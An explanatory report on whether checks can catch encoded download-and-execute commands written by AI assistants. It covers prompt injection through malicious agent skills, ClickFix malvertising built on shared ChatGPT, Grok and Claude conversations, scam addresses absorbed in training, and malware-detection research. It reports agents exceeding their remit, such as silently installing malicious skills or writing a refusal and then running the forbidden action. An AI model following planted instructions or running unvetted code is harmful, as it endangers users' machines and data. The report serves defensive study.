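# Can AI assistants recognize dangerous commands before they emit them?

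## What is an encoded download-and-execute command, and where can it be checked?

AI assistants write commands, which are short lines of text that tell a computer to do things like list files, install software or delete a folder. A person may copy a command into a terminal, the window where a computer accepts typed commands, or the assistant's own software may run it directly. One dangerous kind, the download-and-execute command, fetches a program or script from the network and immediately runs it, so whoever controls the server decides what the machine does next. Attackers often encode the part that does the fetching, using a public rule to rewrite it in different characters, so that a person looking at the command sees a block of seemingly meaningless letters and digits instead of the instruction.

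Software can try to flag such a command at several points, from when the line is written to when the operating system runs it. The information available differs at each point, which limits what a checker can catch there.

### Shells, commands and pipes

A shell is the program that runs the commands typed into a terminal window. GNU's *What is a shell?*, a page of the manual for the widely used shell Bash, defines it as both a command interpreter and a programming language. A command names a program and gives it something to work on. For example, `echo hello` runs echo, which prints whatever follows it. A pipe, written as a vertical bar, sends the output of one program to the next, so `ls | wc -l` lists the files in a folder and counts the lines in that list.

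A shell can run commands typed at the keyboard, read from a file, or passed as a string of text, and that string can be the output of another program. Text that one program outputs as data can therefore run as commands when it is piped into a shell.

The shell also changes the text before running it, so the command that runs can differ a lot from the line on the screen. According to the *Bash Reference Manual*, Bash splits the line into words and operators, parses those into commands and then performs expansions, which replace certain symbols with what they stand for.

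### How an assistant's text becomes an action

A command written by a language model harms nobody until something runs it. In the simplest case, a person copies it from the assistant's answer, pastes it into a terminal and presses Enter. Criminals exploit this habit with a trick called ClickFix, in which they talk someone into pasting a hostile command. The Mac security researcher Wardle (2026) describes the trick in *ClickFix*. One of Wardle's examples is a set of instructions on a public page on the platform of Anthropic, the company behind the assistant Claude.

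In the other route, an application runs the model's command, so nobody has to paste it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the loop that developers build for this. The developer gives the model a list of tools, and to use one, the model outputs a structured request, which for a shell is a short record containing the command. The developer's application extracts the command, runs it and sends back the result, and the model's next reply may be another request. Anthropic writes, "The model never runs anything on its own." *Bash tool*, Anthropic's page on shell commands, makes the application responsible for the shell process and the safety checks. OpenAI's *Shell* describes a similar arrangement, in which commands run either on the developer's machine or in a container, a closed-off environment on OpenAI's servers.

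Writing a command and running it are always separate steps. When an application runs the command, a few lines of the developer's code come between them. When a person pastes it, what comes between them is that person's judgment, which the attacker has usually already tried to influence.

### The three parts of the pattern

An encoded download-and-execute command contains a block of encoded text and a step that decodes it and passes the result to a shell or another interpreter. Decoding reveals an instruction to download something from a network address and run it. In the case from Anthropic's platform, the hidden instruction fetched a loader (a small program that brings in a larger one) for MacSync, malware that steals data.

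The visible line contains an encoded command, which contains little more than the address of the program that does the damage. Even a checker that decodes the command must still judge whether to allow whatever is at that address to run, and harmless software also downloads and runs code. Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware* gives the example of a short script that downloads a web page and runs some of its content. Microsoft considers this script too benign to detect on its own, because a rule against it would also catch too many harmless scripts.

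### Why a search for a word fails

These commands are usually encoded in base64, which lets people send any data through the many systems that, for legacy reasons, handle only a limited set of plain characters. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) describes how it works. Every three bytes of input, or 24 bits, are split into four groups of six bits. Each group is a number from 0 to 63, which a public table maps to a capital letter, a lowercase letter, a digit, the plus sign or the slash.

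The rule encodes the harmless command `echo hello` as `ZWNobyBoZWxsbw==`. The first three letters, "ech", yield the numbers 25, 22, 13 and 40, which correspond to "ZWNo" in the table. The command has ten characters, counting the space, so one is left over after three groups of three. That leftover character becomes two encoded characters, and two equals signs fill the rest of the final group of four.

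A signature rule is a fixed text pattern that a detector searches for. A rule for "hello" does not match the encoded command `ZWNobyBoZWxsbw==`. Adding the word's encoded form, `aGVsbG8=`, to the rule does not help much. That string does not appear in the command either, because the encoding works on groups of three characters, and in the command those groups split the word at different places. PowerShell, the Windows shell, takes encoded commands in UTF-16LE, a character format that uses two bytes for an ordinary letter, so the same command produces yet another string.

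Encoding does not make the text secret, because a person or a detector with the table can instantly reverse the rule.

### Encoding, obfuscation and encryption

Encoding can be reversed without a key, unlike encryption, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as turning readable text into ciphertext with an algorithm and a key. A checker without the key cannot read encrypted content. Josefsson warns that base64 "visually hides" information such as passwords without protecting it, and mentions users who revealed a password by posting a technical log because they did not know this.

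Obfuscation is the broader practice of rewriting code so that it does the same thing but is harder to read or to match against rules. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2023), an entry in a public catalog of attackers' techniques, lists several kinds, including splitting up strings, abusing symbols that have a special meaning in a shell, and using base64, which is built into many languages. An attacker who encodes a command to get it past a rule is therefore obfuscating it, but some encoding isn't obfuscation, such as when a mail program encodes a photograph.

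Encoding alone doesn't show that a command is malicious, although antivirus makers treat it as evidence. According to Microsoft, signatures against obfuscation and encoding techniques make up the vast majority of those for script malware. But plenty of legitimate software also encodes its commands. Microsoft's *about PowerShell exe* documents an option for base64 commands, meant for commands with awkward quotation marks or braces. Microsoft (2006) explained on its PowerShell blog that PowerShell automatically base64-encodes a block of script whenever it starts a second copy of itself to run that block. OpenAI's instructions for its shell tool show developers how to send a zip file into a container as base64.

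Legitimate companies also issue unreadable commands. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026) criticizes Apple for telling system administrators to copy and paste a nearly unintelligible command, in a way that mimicked a ClickFix attack. Encoding, obfuscation and encryption are each a reason to look closer, but none of them proves bad intent.

### Where a check can sit

The earliest check is a self-check, in which the model that wrote a command judges whether it is dangerous. The model has more context than any later checker because it has the user's request, the conversation, and every file and web page it has read. It can therefore check whether anyone asked for a download. This context becomes a weakness under prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in a file, web page or tool result that an assistant reads and may follow. If planted instructions led the model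 to write the command, they are still in its input when it judges the command. The model also has little information about the machine. Anthropic notes that Claude receives a description of each tool and the results of using it, never the code behind it.

An output classifier is a program or model, separate from the assistant, that labels what the assistant has written as safe or dangerous. Its developer chooses whether it reads only the command or the conversation as well. It can check both commands that a person will paste and commands that an application will run, since both appear in the assistant's output.

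The next place to check a command is the command gate, the point in the software around an assistant where a command is allowed or blocked before it runs. In *CARE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat this moment, rather than text generation, as the critical boundary, partly because earlier research found that agents wrote a refusal and sent the forbidden action anyway. Their gate, also called CARE, receives the exact command and a few facts about the file system, such as where the workspace is. It judges each command in isolation, without seeing the user's request, the conversation or the model's reasoning. It therefore cannot distinguish a download the user asked for from one inserted by a web page, unless the difference is visible in the command itself.

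Developers can use different checks at a gate. CARE first converts the command to a standard form, with limited decoding, then scores it by fixed rules and passes only the doubtful cases to a language model. *ClawGuard* (2026), another gate, treats base64 combined with a pipe as a sign of decoding and executing, and holds heavily obfuscated commands until the user approves them. Anthropic's documentation offers a simpler check, a short list of permitted programs, which it calls "a tripwire for obvious mistakes, not an enforcement boundary".

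When a user pastes a command into a terminal, no gate in the assistant's software checks it. The nearest equivalent is a check that macOS makes at the moment of pasting. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* describes an alert for people who do not regularly use Terminal and who paste something from a website, a "chat agent" or a message. This alert depends on where the text came from and on the user's habits, so it can appear whether or not the command is encoded or harmful. The user can override it by clicking "Paste Anyway", an option that MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026) also describes. A separate alert appears when macOS finds known malware in the command.

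The last place to check the command is the operating system at run time. However many layers of encoding a script has, the engine that runs it must eventually receive plain code, and Microsoft's AMSI lets antivirus software scan the code at that point. This is the best defense against encoding itself, although the scanner still has to decide whether the plain code is malicious.

AMSI is a Windows facility, and Wardle found these commands harder to check on a Mac. Gatekeeper and notarization, Apple's safeguards for newly installed software, apply to launching applications, not to commands run in an open terminal. Monitoring new processes does not reliably recover the whole command either, because the shell handles some steps internally and has already carried out part of the line by the time a process appears.

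Defenders can also check a command's effects. MITRE ATT&CK's *User Execution* (2025) advises them to link a suspicious command to the new files and outgoing network connections that follow within minutes. This evidence is strong, but it is available only after the command has started to run.

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what a running command can reach, and it works without judging the command. OpenAI's hosted containers have no outbound network access by default, so the fetch in a download-and-execute command fails there even if nothing flagged the command. Anthropic calls isolation "the real control", and Liu and colleagues present CARE as a supplement to sandboxing.

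### How to measure a checker

Suppose a checker reads 1,000 commands, of which 100 are dangerous. The counts are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of dangerous commands that the checker flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The other ten are misses. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless commands that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The base rate is the share of all commands that are dangerous, here 10%.

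Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Of the 135 flagged commands 90 were dangerous, so precision is about 67%. Researchers often combine precision and detection rate into one number, F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

That comes to about 77% here. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a checker cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. But F1 changes with the base rate, because precision does. If only ten of the thousand commands were dangerous, F1 would drop to about 26% with the same detection and false-positive rates.

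It can also hide the share of dangerous commands that a system misses, which matters most for safety. Liu and colleagues report an F1 of 85.64% and a false-positive rate of 0.91% on their main test set, which they describe as balanced. If that means equal numbers of dangerous and harmless commands, the two figures imply that CARE missed about 24% of the dangerous ones.

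## How do such commands end up in an assistant's output?

An assistant may write a dangerous command because it followed instructions in something it read, a malicious user asked for it, its training data contained a hostile web address, or it took a careless shortcut. Researchers have documented all four causes. The signs a checker can look for differ a lot among them, and encoding appears mainly in commands written by criminals.

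### Hostile add-ons for an agent

OpenClaw is an AI agent with broad access to the computer it runs on. Its users extend it with skills downloaded from a marketplace called ClawHub. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill as a package of written instructions, scripts and tool permissions. When a user's request matches the skill's description, the agent loads the instructions and follows them.

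*ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026), a report by the security company Koi, describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign. They posed as tools such as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and automatic updaters, and each had a "Prerequisites" section claiming that the skill needed another program. The section linked Windows users to a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners cannot look inside, and Mac users to a page with a script to paste into the terminal.

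The script on that page printed an official-looking setup address as a distraction, then decoded a base64 block and passed the result to a shell. The decoded command fetched a second script, which downloaded and ran Atomic Stealer (AMOS), a program that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals can rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month.

Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from public sources and found that 86.3% relied on a fake prerequisite. This is a subtle form of prompt injection because it looks like the setup advice that plenty of legitimate software needs, and it doesn't tell the agent to ignore its rules.

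The agent can run the command itself or pass it on to the user. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examines a skill advertised as fetching data from Yahoo Finance that had no financial function. Its sole purpose was to make the agent relay the installation instructions to the user, who would presumably trust them more if they came from the agent.

Trend Micro, another security company, described 39 related skills in February 2026. The skill file it analyzed contained only a notice that the user had to install a command-line tool first, with a link to a page that held the encoded command. VirusTotal, which runs files past many antivirus engines, labeled the skill benign. OpenClaw would open the page and read the instructions, and whether it carried them out depended on the model behind it.

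Whether the agent installed the skill varied with the model. According to Trend Micro, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the trick and stopped the installation, while with GPT-4o the agent either installed the skill silently or kept prompting the user to install a "driver". This is an observation, not a controlled test. Trend Micro doesn't report the number of attempts for either model, and GPT-4o was more than a year older. The episode is evidence that a model can notice such a trick before acting on it, as a self-check would require, but it doesn't show how often models do so.

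Counts of malicious skills vary widely. Koi's count rose to 824 by 16 February, when the marketplace had more than 10,700 skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites an analysis by the security firm Antiy, which by 5 February had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, 677 of them to one account. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 skills, judged only 49 likely to be malicious, though it too found that fetching and executing outside code was common. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills, just under 1%, in a 20 April snapshot of 66,157.

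All of these figures count uploads rather than victims. Publishing a skill required only one file and an account more than a week old, so one person could post hundreds of near-identical copies with almost no effort. The share of malicious skills on the marketplace is therefore a poor guide to how common dangerous commands would be among those a checker sees on users' machines.

After the February reports, ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal and a second scanner, ClawScan. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the marketplace from February to May 2026 and still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Three of them led to encoded download commands. Two of those three appeared on 17 May and reused the earlier template of a fake prerequisite and a linked page holding the encoded command, but with a new server and different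 malware. ClawHub's automated audit passed one of these two and returned no verdict on the other. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. *From Instructions to Exploits* found that only 23 of its 627 malicious skills were still identifiable in the registry on 15 July, all with a warning label.

### Malicious requests and shared conversations

A criminal can also ask an assistant for the text directly. Kaspersky (2025), a security company, reported on 15 December that attackers had used carefully worded prompts to make ChatGPT write an installation guide for "ChatGPT Atlas for macOS". They trimmed the conversation to only the steps, published it through ChatGPT's sharing feature and bought search ads that led to it. Readers who followed the guide would paste one line into the terminal, which downloaded and ran a script that installed AMOS.

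Kaspersky's announcement does not include the prompts, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT wrote the command or repeated one the attackers supplied. Either way, the attackers got an assistant to present it as help, at a web address people trust.

Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* traces an infection that the security company investigated on 5 December 2025 to the same kind of bait. The victim had searched Google for how to clear disk space on a Mac. Two shared conversations appeared near the top of the results, one with ChatGPT and one with Grok, xAI's assistant. Both gave numbered instructions and described the commands as safe cleanup. The victim opened the ChatGPT conversation and pasted the command, which led to a script that captured the Mac's password, took full administrative control and installed malware that survived a restart. Huntress got similar results from several other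 versions of the search.

In 2026 attackers did the same with Claude. Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* covers a series of search ads from 8 April to 14 June. The ads first led to fake download pages, then from 6 May to shared Claude conversations. Trend Micro saw at least 45 of these conversations by 14 May and at least 61 in the wave that followed. It recorded 626 visits to them across both waves, though a visit does not necessarily mean an infection.

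Zscaler's *ClaudeFix* describes similar conversations from 12 to 19 June, labelled "Shared by Apple Support", probably because the attackers had chosen "Apple Support" as their display name. Both companies found that the pasted command installed MacSync, the malware in Wardle's example. Anthropic banned the accounts that Trend Micro reported, disabled their shared conversations and started work on further protections for the sharing feature.

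The dangerous command is in the output of a conversation that the attacker controlled, perhaps weeks earlier, and the victim sees that conversation as a web page. The victim's own assistant is not involved. A self-check or an output classifier could have caught the command only while the attacker was preparing or sharing the conversation.

### Addresses absorbed in training

In November 2024 a user asked ChatGPT for a script to buy tokens on a cryptocurrency platform that had no official programming interface for trading. ChatGPT wrote one that sent the private key of the user's wallet to a scam site. The user ran it and lost about $2,500 within half an hour. Scammers had spread documentation for their fake service across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that developers use, but nobody had attacked the conversation itself.

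*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was an isolated case. The paper covers malicious web addresses in code generally, not just in download-and-execute commands. The ChatGPT script, for example, sent out a secret but didn't download a program. But a download command also needs an address, and a model that has learned a malicious one could put it in either kind of code.

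The researchers started from two databases of known scam addresses and kept 28,570 pages whose content they could still retrieve. Three language models read the text of these pages and wrote programming requests that could plausibly use it. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote code for those requests. The researchers extracted the addresses from the code and counted a program as malicious if any of three detection services flagged an address in it. Three of the researchers reviewed the requests behind the flagged programs to confirm that a developer might make them innocently.

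On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address. The requests were modeled on scam pages, so the rate for everyday coding is probably much lower.

Chen and colleagues then took the 1,377 requests that had drawn malicious code from all four models and gave them to seven models released in 2025. Depending on the model, between 12.9% and 47.3% of the responses were malicious; Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had the lowest rates. Selecting requests this way inflates the rates, but the test does show that the problem carried over to newer models from several companies.

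Existing defenses helped little. The guardrails the researchers tried, which were output classifiers intended for general safety, caught between 0 and 8.43% of the malicious code. An agent that could search the web did better, but it only reduced the malicious rate from 50.04% to 29.41%. The guardrails' weak result is not very surprising, because the code does what the user asked for in an ordinary way. If a classifier has not encountered the address before, there is little other evidence that the code is malicious.

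### The assistant's own shortcuts

An agent can also run unverified code from the internet with no attacker involved. *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt* (Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman, 2025) analyzed OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, on 93 tasks such as installing a project's dependencies or configuring a database. The study collected more than 12,000 actions from runs with five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and three versions of Claude Sonnet). About 21% of the runs included at least one insecure step, ranging from 16% with GPT-4o to 27% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

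The most common fault in these steps was exposing sensitive information, for instance by writing a password into a script, followed by granting overly broad access to files. Most of the steps did not involve downloads. Downloading code without checking its integrity accounted for 6.8% of the 73 insecure steps by Claude 4 Sonnet, or about five steps out of 3,915. In the two examples that the researchers print, the agent fetched the installers of the developer tools uv and RVM from the tools' own sites and piped them straight into a shell. Neither command was encoded or an attack.

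The researchers found the insecure steps by prompting GPT-4o with the agent's action, task and stated reasoning. On 500 steps they had labeled by hand, this detector caught 11 of the 18 insecure ones (61%) and flagged none of the harmless ones. It might do worse on new steps, because they had used the same 500 to tune the prompt. The 21% figure is therefore more likely too low than too high, although the researchers say most of the missed steps were ambiguous, such as a lax setting that would be acceptable on a test machine.

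Kozak and colleagues also tried to get the agent to correct itself. When they told it why a step was insecure, it produced a secure alternative 70.1% of the time on average. General security reminders worked about 65% of the time. Averaged over all the methods, GPT-4.1 fixed 96.8% of its insecure steps and Claude 4 Sonnet fixed 52.1%. These figures are probably too high. The researchers replayed individual steps after the fact instead of intervening in live runs, and they used the same detector to judge the corrections, so an insecure correction that it missed counted as a success.

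### What each route leaves visible

A hostile skill leaves the most evidence. The ClawHub commands hid the whole download instruction in base64 but left the decoding step and the shell visible, an unusual combination in itself. The conversation is a second clue, because the user asked for something like a video summary and the agent is about to install an unrelated program. A checker that processes the conversation can detect this mismatch, but a gate that receives only the command, like CARE, cannot. A scanner that processes only the skill's files may have even less evidence, since the encoded command can be on another website.

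In the shared Claude conversations that Zscaler examined, base64 hid only the address, so the download and the shell were still visible. The company that runs the assistant can inspect a conversation when someone creates or shares it, and Trend Micro recommends that Anthropic look for shared conversations that contain terminal commands and receive visitors from paid ads. Web filters are little help after that because the page is on the assistant's own site, so the next chance to stop the command is when the victim pastes it.

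A malicious address learned in training comes with no encoded block or suspicious instruction, and the user's request is innocent. Only the address is wrong, so Chen and colleagues recommend looking up every address after the model has written the code. These lookups can catch only addresses that someone has already identified as malicious. The experiment revealed 62 active scam sites that were missing from the databases it started with and that MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet maker, later added to its blocklist.

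Even when an agent's own shortcut is fully visible, its form may not show whether it is dangerous. A rule against piping a download into a shell would have blocked OpenHands from installing uv, which was harmless. But Koi also found two ClawHub skills that hid a command of the same form, unencoded, among hundreds of lines of working code. The command ran whenever the agent used the skill to search a prediction market, and it gave the attacker control of the machine. A checker reading only the agent's own commands would have seen the agent start an ordinary search script.

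## How does malware research detect obfuscated scripts?

Security researchers built detectors for dangerous scripts years before AI assistants began writing commands. Most published work covers PowerShell, because it comes with Windows and attackers often use it to download and run malware. Researchers started with signature rules, moved on to statistics about a script's characters and structure, and now mostly train models on the script's text.

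Some of these detectors look for obfuscated code and others for malicious code. The obfuscation detectors score much higher, but their scores are weak evidence that a detector can recognize an attack.

### Signature rules

Bohannon and Holmes, in *Revoke-Obfuscation*, describe the usual practice in 2017 of searching Windows' logs of PowerShell activity for fixed strings or regular expressions. A regular expression is a pattern with variable parts, so it can match both "color" and "colour". A rule for downloads might search for the command that fetches a web page together with the one that runs text as code.

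Pogosova (2020) notes in *Detecting Obfuscated Scripts With Machine Learning Techniques* that rules written for known attacks are fast and raise few false alarms, but they recognize only those attacks. Defenders tried to cover more variants with if-then rules, which can combine several weak signs, such as a command's length and its number of special characters. Hegde (2018) estimates in *Obfuscated Command Line Detection Using Machine Learning*, a blog post from the security company FireEye, that a real detector of this kind would need tens or hundreds of rules and still have gaps. Defenders would also have to keep rewriting the rules as attackers adapt.

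### Measuring how a script looks

Obfuscation hides the words that detection rules match, but it usually leaves text that looks strange. Counting letters is one way to measure this. In a small experiment that Bohannon and Holmes describe, the four most common letters made up at least 35% of each ordinary script, but only 24% of a script from an attack toolkit that gives its variables random names.

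They extended the idea to the whole alphabet with cosine similarity, which compares two lists of numbers:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a is the vector of letter frequencies in the script, and b is the vector of average letter frequencies in a large collection of scripts. The formula multiplies the matching entries, adds the results, and divides the sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. Identical proportions give a similarity of 1. In informal trials, a score below 0.8 was a reasonable cue to investigate.

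This detection method worked poorly on labeled data. Of the scripts it flagged, 89% were obfuscated, but it found only 37% of the obfuscated scripts, so its F1 score was about 52%.

### Revoke-Obfuscation

Bohannon and Holmes then built a detector, also called Revoke-Obfuscation, that measures a script's syntax as well as its characters. They collected about 408,000 PowerShell files, mostly from GitHub, and reviewed about 7,000 by hand. They added 383 entries from a contest for deceptive scripts and generated another 4,188 with three public obfuscation tools, including Bohannon's Invoke-Obfuscation. The training set had 5,674 clean and 5,590 obfuscated files.

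PowerShell's parser turns each script into a syntax tree, a diagram of its grammatical parts. For a line that lists files and then sorts them, the tree has a pipeline at the top and two commands below it, each with its own name and arguments. The detector calculates 4,098 features from the tree, such as how often each kind of part occurs, which operators the script uses, how long its names are and how they mix uppercase and lowercase letters.

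Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, turns these features into a probability p that the script is obfuscated:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is a feature, each w is a weight that sets how much that feature counts and in which direction, and b is a constant. The second formula converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives about 88% and −2 gives about 12%.

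The weights come from training on labeled scripts. The program scores a script, compares the result with the correct label and adjusts each weight according to how much it contributed to the error. It repeats this many thousands of times.

Bohannon and Holmes trained their detector on a random 80% of the labeled data and tested it on the other 20%, where it reached 96% accuracy and an F1 of 95%. It missed about a tenth as many obfuscated scripts as a check of letter frequency alone and raised half as many false alarms. On the harder task of finding any script an investigator might consider unusual, it caught nearly 90% with a false-positive rate of 5%.

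Five years later, SpecterOps' *Learning Machine Learning Part 1* (2022) praised this work as groundbreaking but found flaws in its data. Will Schroeder, a researcher at the company, reviewed about 10,000 of the labeled scripts and found duplicates, programs in other languages and files that weren't text. About 30% of the detector's weights were zero, so the corresponding features had no effect.

Schroeder cleaned the data, added more than 1,000 scripts, most of them obfuscated with Invoke-Obfuscation, and ran the original detector on 2,941 scripts. It classified 96.9% of them correctly, with 51 false positives and 40 false negatives. Most of the cleaned data came from scripts that Bohannon and Holmes had already used, so the test was not independent.

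About half of the 2,941 scripts were obfuscated, and the counts imply a false-positive rate of about 3.5%. At that rate, if only one script in 1,000 were obfuscated, fewer than 3% of the flagged scripts would be obfuscated.

### Why obfuscated does not mean malicious

Later obfuscation detectors scored even higher. Hegde compared two methods for detecting obfuscated commands in cmd.exe, the older Windows shell. The first calculated features such as length, the share of special characters and entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the characters are. Gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the earlier ones' errors, then classified the commands from those features. The second method was a neural network that read the raw characters. The ordinary commands came from tens of thousands of events on real computers. The trees' precision and detection rate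 were both close to 100%, and the network did slightly worse. Hegde gives no exact false-positive rate.

All of Hegde's obfuscated commands came from one public tool, Invoke-DOSfuscation, so a detector could get a near-perfect score by learning patterns specific to that tool. Hegde acknowledged this and expected worse results on real attacks. The FireEye team also tested the detector on difficult examples they requested from Bohannon, and it caught them all. But Bohannon wrote the tool, so his examples may share its patterns.

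Pogosova's thesis, a project for the security company F-Secure, has a similar weakness. Pogosova made all the obfuscated scripts, half of the data, by running ordinary scripts from open-source projects through two public obfuscators. The best model separated the two halves almost perfectly. *Using Deep Learning to Better Detect Command Obfuscation*, by Tang at Adobe, reports an F1 of 98.9% for a neural network. Most of the network's errors were lightly obfuscated commands that it missed.

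Pogosova's and Hegde's studies tested only whether their detectors could recognize obfuscation, though Pogosova calls it a reliable sign of malicious code and Hegde writes that it signals malicious intent in the overwhelming majority of cases. Pogosova's obfuscated scripts were ordinary open-source code, so a detector that correctly flagged them all would have flagged many harmless programs.

Hendler, Kels and Rubin (2019) write in *AMSI-Based Detection of Malicious PowerShell Code Using Contextual Embeddings* that many malicious samples are not obfuscated and many benign ones are. Their earlier study, *Detecting Malicious PowerShell Commands using Deep Neural Networks* (2018), supports this with figures from Microsoft's own network, where 1,655 of at most 60,098 clean commands used PowerShell's option for encoded commands. A detector that flagged every such command as malicious would have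 a false-positive rate of at least 2.7%, far above the 0.1% the researchers considered practical.

An obfuscation detector also can't catch a malicious command that isn't obfuscated. Even a perfect one would miss the unencoded download command that Koi found in two ClawHub skills. Elastic's *Suspicious Powershell Script*, a detection rule in a commercial security product, uses machine learning to find scripts with unusual characteristics such as obfuscation, but gives its alerts only low severity.

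### Learning to recognize malicious commands

*Malicious PowerShell Detection via Machine Learning* (Fang, 2018) describes a detector that FireEye also built for malicious PowerShell. The software decodes any base64, marks items such as web addresses, splits the text into words and reduces different spellings of the same option to one form. It then turns the words into numbers for a classifier. FireEye used the detector in real investigations, where it found attacks that older signatures had missed. Fang doesn't publish the size of the dataset, the detection rate or the false-positive rate, so readers can't tell how many attacks it missed.

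Hendler and colleagues' 2018 dataset had 66,388 distinct commands, of which 6,290 were malicious. Most of the malicious ones came from running known malware in a sandbox. For the final test, they held back 471 malicious commands that Microsoft's security experts had contributed, along with 12,004 clean ones. They decoded commands that used PowerShell's encoding option before classifying them, because the detectors could learn nothing useful from the encoded text.

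The study compared several ways of analyzing a command. One counted words, another counted every three-character sequence, and a third used a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters along the text. Each filter learns to respond to a short pattern, and later layers combine the responses into a score.

The researchers first used cross-validation, in which they trained on half of the training data, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The table compares the detection rates from cross-validation with those from the final test, at two false-positive rates.

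| Detector | Cross-validation, 0.1% false positives | Final test, 0.1% | Cross-validation, 0.01% | Final test, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-character sequences | 98% | 83% | 95% | 66% |
| Four-layer neural network | 96% | 76% | 89% | 65% |
| Word counts | 93% | 50% | 87% | 35% |

Every detector did worse on the experts' commands, some of which probably came from malware that was absent from the training data. Combining the character sequences with the neural network raised detection on the final test to 89% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and to 72% at a rate of 0.01%. The network detected 42 additional commands, 15 of which contained alternating digits and letters, usually in the name of a download site. The three-character method could not learn that pattern because the letters changed each time.

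This study also shows that AUC, a popular summary score, can hide large differences between detectors. AUC is the area under a curve of detection rate against false-positive rate, and it equals the chance that a detector scores a random malicious command above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. All the detectors had an AUC between 0.985 and 0.990, yet in cross-validation their detection rates at 0.01% false positives ranged from 73% to 95%.

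The 2019 study used 5,383 malicious and 111,593 benign pieces of code, from single commands to whole scripts, captured at run time through Microsoft's AMSI. The researchers trained on data from May to July 2018 and tested on data from August to October.

The researchers also used about 368,000 unlabeled scripts to teach the detector which PowerShell words occur in similar contexts. A command and its standard abbreviation, for example, get similar numerical representations, so the detector can recognize one after learning from the other. The best detector used this step and caught 89.4% of the malicious code at a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%, compared with 77.5% for the same design without it. The antivirus company that supplied the data began using the best detector in April 2019.

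Even a 0.1% false positive rate can produce many false alarms. Hendler and colleagues counted about 177 million PowerShell command-line events in one week at that company. If a detector checked each event separately and almost all were harmless, that rate would produce about 177,000 false alarms.

### Language models that read scripts

More recent detectors often start with a language model already trained on a large amount of text or code. *Intrusion Detection at Scale with the Assistance of a Command-line Language Model* (Lin, Guo and Chen, 2024) trains one on tens of millions of command lines, partly because handwritten rules miss many attacks and generalize poorly to new ones.

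The security company CrowdStrike tested a much larger model on five scripting languages, including Bash, which is common on Linux. In *AutoMalDesc*, Apostu, Preda and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 900 carefully checked scripts. This first version labeled 157,126 more scripts, and the researchers trained a second version on the original 900 and the 101,277 whose labels passed checks for consistency and confidence.

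Accuracy on 3,636 test scripts rose from 83.1% for the original Llama to 91.5% for the second version. It rose from 92.4% to 96.3% on Bash and from 94.2% to 95.3% on PowerShell. The largest improvement was on Batch, the scripting language of cmd.exe, from 52.7% to 82.4%.

The Batch figure is less impressive than it looks, because 594 of the 820 Batch scripts in the test were harmless and a checker that called every one harmless would have scored 72%. The paper's results table gives accuracy but not separate detection and false-positive rates, so readers can't tell how many attacks the model would miss at a tolerable number of false alarms. The researchers found obfuscation in "at least 6%" of the test scripts, so the overall score is a poor measure of performance on obfuscated code.

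Human reviewers noticed that the second version's written explanations sometimes exaggerated the risk of harmless scripts. The original Llama made the opposite error with one malicious JavaScript file, which it misidentified as a clean copy of a known library. The second version correctly identified the file as an attack that infects visitors to a web page.

Language models also perform inconsistently on logs from whole computers. In one stage of *HIDBench* (2026), models read command lines from recorded attacks and select the suspicious ones. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that newer ones have replaced, had a false-positive rate of at most 0.04% on three datasets from DARPA, the US defense research agency. Its precision on the three datasets was 69%, 86% and 100%.

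*HIDBench* reports the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well a detector's answers match the correct labels, but its main results do not list detection rates. These can be estimated from MCC because, when harmless items greatly outnumber malicious ones, MCC is approximately the square root of the product of precision and detection rate. On the log dataset with 86% precision, MCC was 0.283, which implies that the model found only about 9% of the malicious items. On the log dataset with 100% precision, MCC implies that the same model found about 96%.

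Script length also makes detection difficult. Fu, Song and colleagues (2025) still call detecting malicious PowerShell an open challenge, partly because attackers usually hide the harmful commands in scripts too long for typical models to process. Apostu and colleagues report a similar limit for long PowerShell and JavaScript files. Length matters less for a one-line command, although the program it downloads may be long.

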